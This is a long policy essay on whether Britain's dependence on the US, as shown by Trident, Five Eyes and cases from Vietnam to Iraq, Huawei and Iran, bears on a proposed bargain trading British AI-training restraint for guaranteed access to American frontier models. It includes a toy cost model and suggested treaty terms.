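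The Trident Commission, a group of British politicians and officials convened by the think tank BASIC, examined in 2014 how long Britain could keep Trident in service if the Americans stopped helping. According to BASIC's summary of press coverage, the deterrent would last "months at best". That seems inconsistent with missiles that need servicing only every few years, but the Commission may have assumed a complete withdrawal that also stopped spare parts and technical support. A submarine carrying freshly serviced missiles could presumably remain able to launch them for longer.

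The United States could therefore weaken Trident only slowly, which affects its leverage over Britain. A president could not stop a British launch during a crisis, but he could leave a later prime minister with a deteriorating force. Access to a model over an API gives Britain no equivalent of the missiles already at sea, but a copy of the weights on a British system would be roughly equivalent.

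Ending Britain's dependence on Trident would be difficult. Chatham House thinks that a British-made missile would be slow and expensive to develop, and that French missiles might not fit British submarines. Buying from France would also mean depending on another ally, and Marine Le Pen, the French nationalist leader, opposes sharing the French deterrent. Dombey reports that David Manning, a former ambassador to Washington who was Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser before the Iraq war, told a House of Lords committee that it was "very difficult to imagine" how Britain would defend itself if Trump ended nuclear cooperation.

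### Vietnam, the Caribbean and Iran

Britain has refused Washington on important matters while depending on it. President Johnson repeatedly asked Harold Wilson, Prime Minister from 1964, to send troops to Vietnam, even a token force. Wilson sent none, and in 1966 he publicly dissociated Britain from the American bombing of targets near Hanoi and Haiphong. Britain's first Polaris submarine did not enter service until 1968, so Johnson could have held up the missiles while Wilson was refusing him, but the Americans delivered them.

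Wilson still gave the United States general diplomatic support and did not condemn the war as a whole. Polaris may have been one reason, but the pound was weak, and Washington was helping to arrange loans to support it. Britain's financial dependence explains his caution at least as well as its nuclear dependence does.

For years Britain gave the US Coast Guard intelligence that helped it intercept boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean. Then American forces began attacking such boats and killing the people aboard. In 2025 Britain stopped passing on intelligence about the boats because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit, according to Bertrand (2025), in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* dates the decision to more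 than a month before it became public that November. By the time that analysis appeared, the strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific had killed 83 people.

The British government did not announce the decision, which became known through CNN's sources. Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted that Downing Street did not deny the story. A spokesperson said only that Britain does not comment on intelligence and that the United States was its "closest ally" on intelligence (Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025)).

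The Dutch were more open than the British. According to a letter to Tulsi Gabbard from two Democratic members of Congress (Himes and Castro, 2025), the heads of the two Dutch intelligence agencies said publicly in October that they had begun sharing less with the United States, including on Russia. The Netherlands is not in Five Eyes and presumably has less to lose. Dependence may therefore have affected how openly Britain disagreed more than whether it disagreed, although British governments rarely discuss intelligence anyway.

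Britain also resisted the United States over the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran without consulting London. The government at first refused to let American forces use British bases for the campaign, but by the next day it had agreed to "specific and limited" defensive operations, according to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Adjusting to new realities* (2026). Britain took no part in the offensive.

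That change could have been a concession to American pressure. But by then Iran had begun striking Gulf states and Britain had sent RAF aircraft to help defend them, so ministers had a new reason to allow defensive flights. If it was a concession, it did little to satisfy Trump, who complained two days later that Starmer was "not Winston Churchill". Lord McDonald, a former head of the Foreign Office, agreed with staying out of the offensive but told the committee that Britain could have been more forthcoming about the bases.

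Starmer's decision seems to have done Britain little harm beyond drawing insults. When the committee agreed its text in mid-April, it saw no imminent threat to British access to core American capabilities. AISI also received Mythos Preview that month, though Anthropic made that choice, not the White House.

In each of these disputes Washington wanted troops, information or bases that Britain could withhold, as Heath did in 1973. Britain would have no such option in most disputes over AI.

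### Iraq and Huawei

The invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the most serious case of a British government going along with Washington, and the best documented. In July 2002, eight months before the war, Blair wrote to President Bush that he would be with him "whatever". The official inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, found that the policy was based partly on ministers' fear that vital areas of cooperation with the United States would suffer if Britain did not give its full support, and partly on their belief that Britain could influence American policy better from the inside.

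There is good evidence that Blair was not simply giving in. He believed that Saddam Hussein was dangerous, and he had argued for military intervention against brutal governments since the Kosovo war of 1999. Shortly before the invasion, when Blair's government risked losing a vote in Parliament, Bush told him that Britain could stay out of the fighting. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, also said publicly that the United States could go ahead without British troops.

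Chilcot's inquiry also concluded that Britain could have held to its own conditions for war without lasting or fundamental damage to the relationship, noting that the two countries had kept working closely together despite disagreeing over Suez, Vietnam and other crises. If that is right, fear of losing American cooperation helped to take Britain into a war even though Washington had not threatened to withdraw it. I find this the most worrying precedent for an AI agreement, because a promise from Washington never to use access as leverage would not have changed Blair's calculation.

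The British government's reversal on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, looks at first like a plainer case of obedience. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G mobile networks, although American officials had warned that allies who used Huawei would endanger intelligence sharing. In July it banned purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of that year and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

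However, the American warnings came before the January decision and did not prevent it. The supply of chips changed in May, when the US Commerce Department stopped factories anywhere in the world from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence. Huawei would have to find other components, and the National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risks. Conservative MPs who distrusted China were also rebelling against the policy.

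The innocent explanation is usually that Britain followed its own experts and was not protecting its place in Five Eyes. I think this is probably correct, but it isn't very reassuring, because the experts changed their advice in response to an American rule on chips. That rule changed British policy within two months, after a threat to intelligence sharing had failed to. The same kind of rule still applies to foreign-made AI chips, so the United States may be able to influence British AI policy without threatening intelligence sharing.

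Britain did not follow American policy on China generally after the Huawei dispute. In January 2026 Starmer visited Beijing, where he agreed a partnership on services, and his government approved a new Chinese embassy in London. The Lords committee expected such cooperation with China to cause friction with Washington, where both Republicans and Democrats want to restrain China.

### Britain compared with its allies

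If dependence on American intelligence determined foreign policy, the Five Eyes countries would have made similar choices about America's wars. The table also includes France, which is outside the partnership.

| Country | In Five Eyes | Nuclear protection | Vietnam | Invasion of Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | British warheads on American missiles | No troops | Joined |
| Australia | Yes | American | Sent troops | Joined |
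| Canada | Yes | American | No troops | Stayed out |
| New Zealand | Yes | American until 1986 | Sent troops | Stayed out |
| France | No | French warheads and missiles | No troops | Opposed it |

Five Eyes members split over both wars, along different lines each time. Canada is the most useful comparison because it relied on the United States at least as heavily as Britain did. The two countries defend North American airspace together, and Canada's economy depends on American trade. Yet Canada stayed out of the invasion of Iraq and kept its place in Five Eyes. New Zealand is a weaker test because Washington had already stopped sharing much of its intelligence with it in a dispute over nuclear ships, and so had less left to withdraw.

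Canada and Britain also behaved similarly in the Caribbean. Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025).

France is the natural comparison for testing whether Trident has constrained British foreign policy. According to Dombey, Charles de Gaulle turned down the offer that Macmillan accepted in 1962 because he did not trust the Americans and wanted France to take its own nuclear decisions. France then built its own missiles and warheads. In 2003 it led the opposition to the Iraq war while Britain joined the invasion, as one would expect if Trident constrained Britain.

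But France has fought beside the United States quite often. The Lords committee lists Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the Balkans as joint British and American campaigns, and France and Canada took part in the last three. Trident is therefore not needed to explain most of Britain's military cooperation with the United States, since allies with very different nuclear arrangements did much the same. The Iraq invasion is the only campaign on the list that nuclear dependence could explain, though Germany also opposed it while relying on American nuclear protection.

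The comparison cannot go much further, because only Britain gets its missiles from another country. Any effect of Trident is mixed up with everything else that distinguishes Britain, including its language, its military habits and the views of whoever is Prime Minister. Votes at the United Nations would provide many more cases than wars do, but a high rate of agreement with the United States would not show whether Britain had been pressed into it or already held the same opinion.

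### Strong constraint or shared interest

Of the scholars who gave evidence to the Lords committee, Suzanne Doyle, a historian at the University of East Anglia, makes the strongest claim of constraint. She told it that no other nuclear state depends so heavily on another for its advanced weapons, and that the United States has used this leverage to influence British policy. Dombey uses the word "subservience". Evie Aspinall, director of the British Foreign Policy Group, told the committee that Britain has long "hinged its foreign policy so closely" to America's. The Liberal Democrats argue in *Britain’s nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It’s time to change that* that American support for European security now depends on Europeans doing what Trump wants on trade and China.

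People who have run the relationship tend to describe it as based on shared interests. Nigel Sheinwald, another former ambassador to Washington, told the Lords committee that the two countries have traditionally had a similar view of the world and willingness to intervene in it. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that their interests were still very similar, though not identical. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, said that ending American support for Trident would be a "huge and fundamental break".

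These officials' evidence deserves weight because they saw the papers and sat in the meetings. But having spent careers looking after an alliance, they may have stopped noticing the options it ruled out. Manning, one of these officials, described an "alibi mentality" in which Britain assumed that the Americans would come to its rescue and let its own forces decline. Dependence of this kind constrains a country even without obedience, because weaker forces leave it able to do fewer things alone, whether or not Washington approves of them.

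Both sides might accept that Britain gets less influence in return than it hopes. The Lords committee observed that the Biden administration left Afghanistan quickly in 2021 against British advice. Blair had expected his support to give him a say in American policy, and Chilcot's inquiry concluded that he overestimated his influence. If dependence brought no influence and independence carried little penalty, it would be strange for prime ministers to keep choosing dependence unless the intelligence and the missiles were worth having for themselves, which they probably are.

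Parliament has grown more concerned about this dependence. In March 2026 the Joint Committee urged the government to plan for a relationship less dependent on American nuclear, intelligence and conventional support, and in April the Lords committee found the present degree of reliance "no longer tenable". Neither recommended a break with the United States. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, answering for the government, told the Joint Committee that he did not accept the premise of "de-risking" the relationship.

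Blythe Crawford, a retired air commodore, gave the Joint Committee the argument that applies best to AI. He warned that sharing a capability can create a "strategic veto", because a partner can delay or refuse components, software updates or support when they are needed, leaving Britain unable to use equipment it owns.

### Restraint that leaves no record

Open threats are easier to study than self-restraint. A government that wants to protect its access will often avoid a policy before anyone objects, so Washington has no need to threaten it. Ministers will give another reason for their choice, which may also be true. If officials decide that raising an option is pointless, it may never reach a minister. The public record would look the same whether Britain had dropped a proposal this way or had never wanted it.

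The best-known disputes are also a misleading guide to how far dependence has constrained Britain, because they are the occasions when a government decided that the issue was worth a quarrel. A list of them would include Vietnam and Iran but leave out a tax that the Treasury quietly set a little lower or a speech that the Foreign Office softened, so it would make Britain look bolder than it may be from day to day.

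Some kinds of evidence could still reveal it:

- Private papers in which officials recommend against a policy that ministers preferred, and give the risk to intelligence or Trident as the reason. The Chilcot inquiry found something close to this because it could read Blair's notes and question the people who advised him.
- Court proceedings that force a government to explain itself. The warnings about intelligence in the Binyam Mohamed case became public because ministers had to justify keeping seven paragraphs secret.
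- A change of behaviour when the dependence changes. The nuclear agreement of 1958 came up for renewal about every ten years until the two governments extended it indefinitely in 2024. If fear of losing it mattered, Britain should have been more careful in the years just before a renewal, and should be a little freer now.
- A policy that similar countries adopted and Britain didn't, where British ministers had shown interest and no domestic reason explains the difference.

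None of these would be conclusive by itself. The Iraq war began a year before the 2004 renewal, for example, but Blair had plenty of other reasons to join it, and a careful government would have wanted to please Washington in any year. Historians also have to wait for the records, because British government papers normally become public after 20 years, and those about nuclear weapons and intelligence often stay closed for longer.

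In AI policy, the hold on AISI's access in the autumn of 2026 did not stop Burnham from publishing his proposed guardrails that December. If officials persuaded him to leave out stronger measures for fear of Washington's reaction, the papers recording that advice would normally stay closed until the 2040s.

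## Whether British restraint would earn lasting access

Britain has been through a similar negotiation over the atomic bomb. Franklin Roosevelt promised it full cooperation during the Second World War, but Congress overrode the promise in 1946. Washington later offered to supply Britain with bombs if it cut back its own programme. Cooperation returned in 1958, after Britain had built a hydrogen bomb.

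### The atomic bomb, 1943 to 1958

Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, and British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project. Each leader promised not to use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. Churchill also gave up any claim to the industrial benefits of atomic energy beyond what the President thought fair. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, they agreed that full military and commercial cooperation would continue after the war until both governments decided to end it.

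Neither document bound Congress, and hardly anyone there knew they existed. Roosevelt's staff had misfiled the American copy of the Hyde Park paper. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which barred American officials from sharing atomic information with any other country. In January 1947 Clement Attlee's government decided to build a British bomb.

In 1949 American officials proposed something close to the restraint bargain. If Britain curtailed its programme, it could have American-made bombs sooner than it could make its own, but most of them would stay in North America until a war. The British refused to depend on another country for such important weapons, but offered instead to limit their programme in return for bombs. Senior American officials and senators opposed the deal. It collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist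 in the British programme who had spied for the Soviet Union, in February 1950.

Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and its first fully successful hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Congress amended the law in 1958, but allowed the fullest sharing of weapon designs only with a country that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The committee responsible for the bill explained that a country needed to be able to make several kinds of weapon by itself, with its own laboratories, factories and test site, and that testing a few bombs would not be enough. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. They still exchange nuclear designs and materials under it.

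This history suggests that capability earned Britain its access and that abstention would not have. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 also frightened Washington into wanting allied scientists' help. President Eisenhower promised that month to ask Congress for the change, two weeks before Britain's successful test. Capability was not enough for France, which tested a bomb in 1960 but got little American help with weapons until the 1970s. Still, Congress had barred by law any country without a weapons programme from receiving the designs.

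### Allies that gave up the bomb

Other allies benefited from nuclear restraint. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, joined NATO the next year, and has had American protection ever since. Its air force trained to drop American bombs in a war. Japan also got American protection, along with reactors and enriched uranium, and since 1988 has had advance American consent to extract plutonium from its used fuel. South Korea abandoned a secret weapons programme under American pressure in the 1970s. American troops stayed, and South Korea learned enough from imported reactors to export its own.

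These bargains have lasted for decades, longer than any AI agreement would need to. But Germany, Japan and South Korea all kept the industry and engineers needed to build a nuclear weapon within a few years, so Washington always had a reason to keep them satisfied. They also host American bases that would be hard to replace.

Taiwan did less well. It gave up nuclear weapons work under American pressure in the 1970s, but this did not protect its defence treaty with the United States. Washington had a larger interest in relations with Beijing, and in 1979 it recognised Beijing instead and gave notice to end the treaty. Taiwan gave up weapons work again under American pressure in 1988.

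The supply of civil nuclear fuel is a closer parallel to AI models than American protection is, and it was less secure. In 1978 Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports, including those under existing agreements. The European Community, which included Britain, at first declined to renegotiate, and Washington briefly halted uranium shipments to it. By then Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were already enriching uranium together through a company called Urenco, so they had another source of supply.

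The allies also got something different from what Britain wants now. An American president could protect Germany without giving it control of a weapon. Washington could likewise use its best models to find flaws in British networks without letting Britain run them, but that would do little for hospitals and businesses that want to use the models themselves.

### What Britain could promise not to do

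The obvious promise for Britain to make would be not to train a model above a set amount of computation. Belfield, whose proposal for trading chips for oversight comes closest to this bargain, described 10²⁶ operations in 2024 as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that Cosine is using, has about 5,400 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Britain would need about seven months to reach the threshold with every chip running nonstop at full theoretical speed, and in practice probably more than a year. Belfield expected that a training run 2,000 times larger than the threshold might be possible by 2030.

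Britain would also struggle to build the data centres needed to train frontier models. The government admits that some data-centre projects face waits of fifteen years for a grid connection, and industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Britain would therefore give up almost nothing in the next few years by promising not to train such models, and Washington would know this.

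A promise covering all frontier training on British soil could restrict Google DeepMind, whose London staff help build Google's models. Washington would be unlikely to reward Britain for restricting an American company. The promise would therefore have to be limited to British-owned developers and publicly funded training, and there is currently very little of either at the frontier.

Britain has more to offer if it promises to stay out of other people's projects. It could agree not to join an allied frontier programme of the kind Leicht describes, to which it would otherwise contribute researchers and intelligence about threats. It could also give up latency, the ability to build a good model quickly in an emergency. That would be the most dangerous concession, because Britain would lose its protection if the United States broke its promise of access.

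### Why Washington might pay anyway

An American government might make concessions to prevent a project it thought insecure. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could yet reliably defend against criminal gangs or dishonest employees, let alone a capable state. A British or European laboratory with weaker defences would give China another place to steal from. However, Washington could instead help secure the laboratory or refuse it chips, and refusing chips would demand less of it than guaranteeing access. Theft also looks less dangerous when Chinese companies already publish weights for models only months behind the frontier.

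Britain's promise could be worth more as part of a wider agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs, and some kinds of research, until development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's safer applications in the meantime. An American president who wanted such an agreement would need other countries to join, and a capable country that had already accepted limits might help persuade them. Access would also be easiest to guarantee under such an agreement, because a copy of the weights in Britain would no longer fall out of date within months if nobody was training stronger models.

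The Trump administration does not currently want a stronger agreement. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Within days, all of them had backed principles that favour existing regulators, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The administration might even hold British support for such an agreement against Britain.

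American developers may be more receptive. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) cites a source quoted by CNBC, who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told leaders at the G7 summit in June that international cooperation should include structured access to frontier models and trade in chips, and should exclude China. He was offering access in return for joining a coalition, and nothing in the report suggests that countries would have to stop building.

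Hosting American facilities has helped Britain gain access before. In 1960 Harold Macmillan let American submarines use Holy Loch in Scotland while Britain was arranging to buy an American missile. Land for data centres is much less valuable to Washington than a submarine base near the Soviet Union was, and Britain's grid delays reduce its value further. Building Britain's own AI capability is still more often suggested as a way to secure access. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports the journalist Tom Ough's argument that open-weight models and more data centres would give Britain leverage.

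### The planned G20 pact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in December 2026. Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027 (dates from IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). The 10 Downing Street statement of 30 November sets out his four guardrails but does not mention British restraint or a guaranteed supply of American models.

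At the United Nations in September, Burnham said that common standards would "ensure the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He probably meant access for testers, since he told MPs that independent experts might work inside the laboratories (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He also said that developers should concentrate models in the hands of "good actors". Britain could use that principle to ask for a place among them, though Burnham did not.

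The plan is still vague enough to change. Politico, as relayed in Greek by enikos.gr, reports that officials would first seek technical standards that companies could largely police themselves, and then a formal international agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. A Labour MP told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. The officials who prepare the summits usually settle the outline of an agreement by about March, so a restraint bargain would need a sponsor in the British government soon.

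Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise, which Britain might have traded, to other countries without publicly asking for models in return. There are good safety reasons for this, and the offer should win support for the compact. But it makes British help less exclusive, and so less valuable to Washington.

Britain may also be exercising diplomatic restraint for nothing. Twenty-two countries signed a declaration on frontier AI safety that Finland and Norway had brought to the United Nations in September, but neither Britain nor the United States signed it. According to mitk.am, an Armenian news site, a person familiar with the British government's thinking said the government feared that signing formal agreements at that stage could alienate the White House. The same week, news broke that the White House had asked developers to withhold models from AISI.

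### The commitment problem

Even if Washington offered a good bargain, Britain would have to fulfil its side at the start, by disbanding its team or never assembling one, while Washington would fulfil its side gradually, by supplying each new model. After a few years, the British researchers would have moved to other employers and the chips would be obsolete. Washington could then reduce the supply without fearing that Britain would soon build its own models.

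Britain was in a similar position with missiles. In 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, because it expected to buy Skybolt from the United States, so it had no replacement when President Kennedy cancelled Skybolt too. Macmillan got Polaris instead, partly because he could remind Kennedy that Britain had let American submarines use Holy Loch. A prime minister who had lost access to American AI models might have no comparable favour to point to.

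Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) is about how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but two of its reasons why such promises are weak also apply to an ally waiting for models. The penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. The officials who make a promise are also replaced by others who want different things. Patell and Guest add that American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries. Voters might care more about a promise to an ally, though few would notice a delayed model.

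Patell and Guest's remedies include making a broken promise more damaging to the party that breaks it, and taking steps that make the promise difficult or impossible to break. For Britain, holding a copy of the weights comes closest to the second remedy, because Washington could not take them back after delivering them.

The British promise also involves a trade-off. If Britain could start training again within weeks, its threat to do so would be credible, but Washington might reasonably ask what it was getting in return for access. If Britain gave up the ability, Washington would get more from the deal but have less reason to keep providing access. Germany and Japan managed this trade-off by giving up nuclear weapons and keeping their nuclear industries. The nearest equivalent for Britain would be a limit on the size of training runs that left it free to keep a skilled team.

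### When restraint would pay

Invented numbers make the choice easier to see. Suppose Britain can either accept restraint and rely on American models, with open-weight models as its only backup, or keep a better fallback of its own. All the figures are in billions of pounds a year:

- B is the added benefit that Washington gives in return for restraint, such as a guaranteed supply of chips.
- c is the yearly cost of the fallback, which Britain saves if it accepts restraint.
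- f is the share of the year in which American access fails.
- F and O are what the fallback and the open-weight models would be worth over a full year without American access.

Restraint benefits Britain if what it gains and saves (B + c) is greater than what it loses by having the weaker backup when access fails (f × (F − O)).

Let B be 4 and c be 5, so restraint is worth 9 a year before any failure. How much failure Britain could tolerate depends on how much better its fallback would be than an open-weight model:

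| F − O | Break-even share of the year | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Restraint always pays | – |
| 20 | 45% | 164 |
| 60 | 15% | 55 |
| 200 | 4.5% | 16 |

A fallback barely better than free models is not worth keeping, because even if American access failed all year, having the fallback would leave Britain only 5 better off. A small national model that lags the frontier has this problem. Even if the fallback's advantage over free models (F − O) were 20, American access would have to fail for nearly half the year to justify the fallback's cost, and no disruption on record since 2025 has been that bad.

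The figure of 200 represents a crisis, such as a wave of AI-enabled attacks on British networks, when a better model is worth ten times as much. If every failure happened in a crisis, Britain could tolerate only 16 days of failure a year, or about 82 days over a five-year agreement. The June 2026 cut-off lasted 19 days, but it should count for much less in this calculation because it did not come during a British emergency and other good models stayed available. However, the cuts in intelligence sharing described earlier mostly came during disputes, which is a reason to doubt that future failures would be spread evenly across ordinary weeks.

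If access fails in both ordinary times and crises, the value of restraint depends on the proportions. If access fails for 10% of the year and a fifth of that time falls in crises, the expected loss is 8% of 20 plus 2% of 200, or 5.6, and restraint is still worthwhile. If half of that time falls in crises, the expected loss rises to 11 and restraint is no longer worthwhile.

The formula assumes that Britain keeps B even while the models are unavailable. If B stopped too, the break-even when F − O is 20 would fall from 45% to 37.5%, while the crisis figure would stay at about 16 days.

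It also assumes that restraint leaves f unchanged, but the commitment problem is a reason to expect f to rise. Take the crisis figures again, and suppose that American models are worth 300 more than open-weight ones, and so 100 more than the British fallback. Suppose also that Britain loses access for 2% of the year if it has a fallback, and for 4% if it doesn't, because Washington no longer fears a rival project. Britain then loses 2 with the fallback and 12 without it. The difference of 10 is more than the 9 that restraint was worth, even though 4% is below the break-even in the table.

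### Terms that would make the bargain firmer

Britain could reduce both the chance of a failure and its cost by insisting on particular terms:

- **Treaty status and an act of Congress.** The Quebec and Hyde Park promises failed partly because they were secret agreements between two leaders. A later Congress can override a treaty in American law, but it would have to do so knowingly. Britain should want the promise to bind every department that controls models or chips.
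- **Weights held in Britain from the first day.** Washington should deliver the first model before Britain's restraint begins, and each new one soon after its release.
- **Notice long enough to rebuild.** If Britain would need a year to produce a useful model, six months' notice leaves it exposed for the other six. The agreement should also have no clause like the one that let Washington suspend the Technology Prosperity Deal without notice because of a trade dispute.
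- **Release from restraint on breach.** Britain's promise should lapse automatically if access fails for longer than a stated period, perhaps 14 days, or if a model's performance falls below an agreed level. Otherwise the governments would have to argue about whether a breach had happened.
- **A permitted fallback.** The text should say that Britain may adapt open-weight models, keep a trained team and hold a reserve of chips.
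- **A short first term.** A promise lasting two years would let Britain leave before its researchers had dispersed, and would give Washington a regular reason to keep its side of the bargain.

Washington would probably find release on breach the easiest to accept, since a government that intends to keep its word gives up nothing by agreeing to it. A refusal would therefore be some evidence of American intentions. Delivery of the weights would be much harder to agree, because developers would have to consent and American officials would worry about theft. Without the weights, release would only free Britain to start training after access had failed, which would not help in a crisis that lasted a few weeks.
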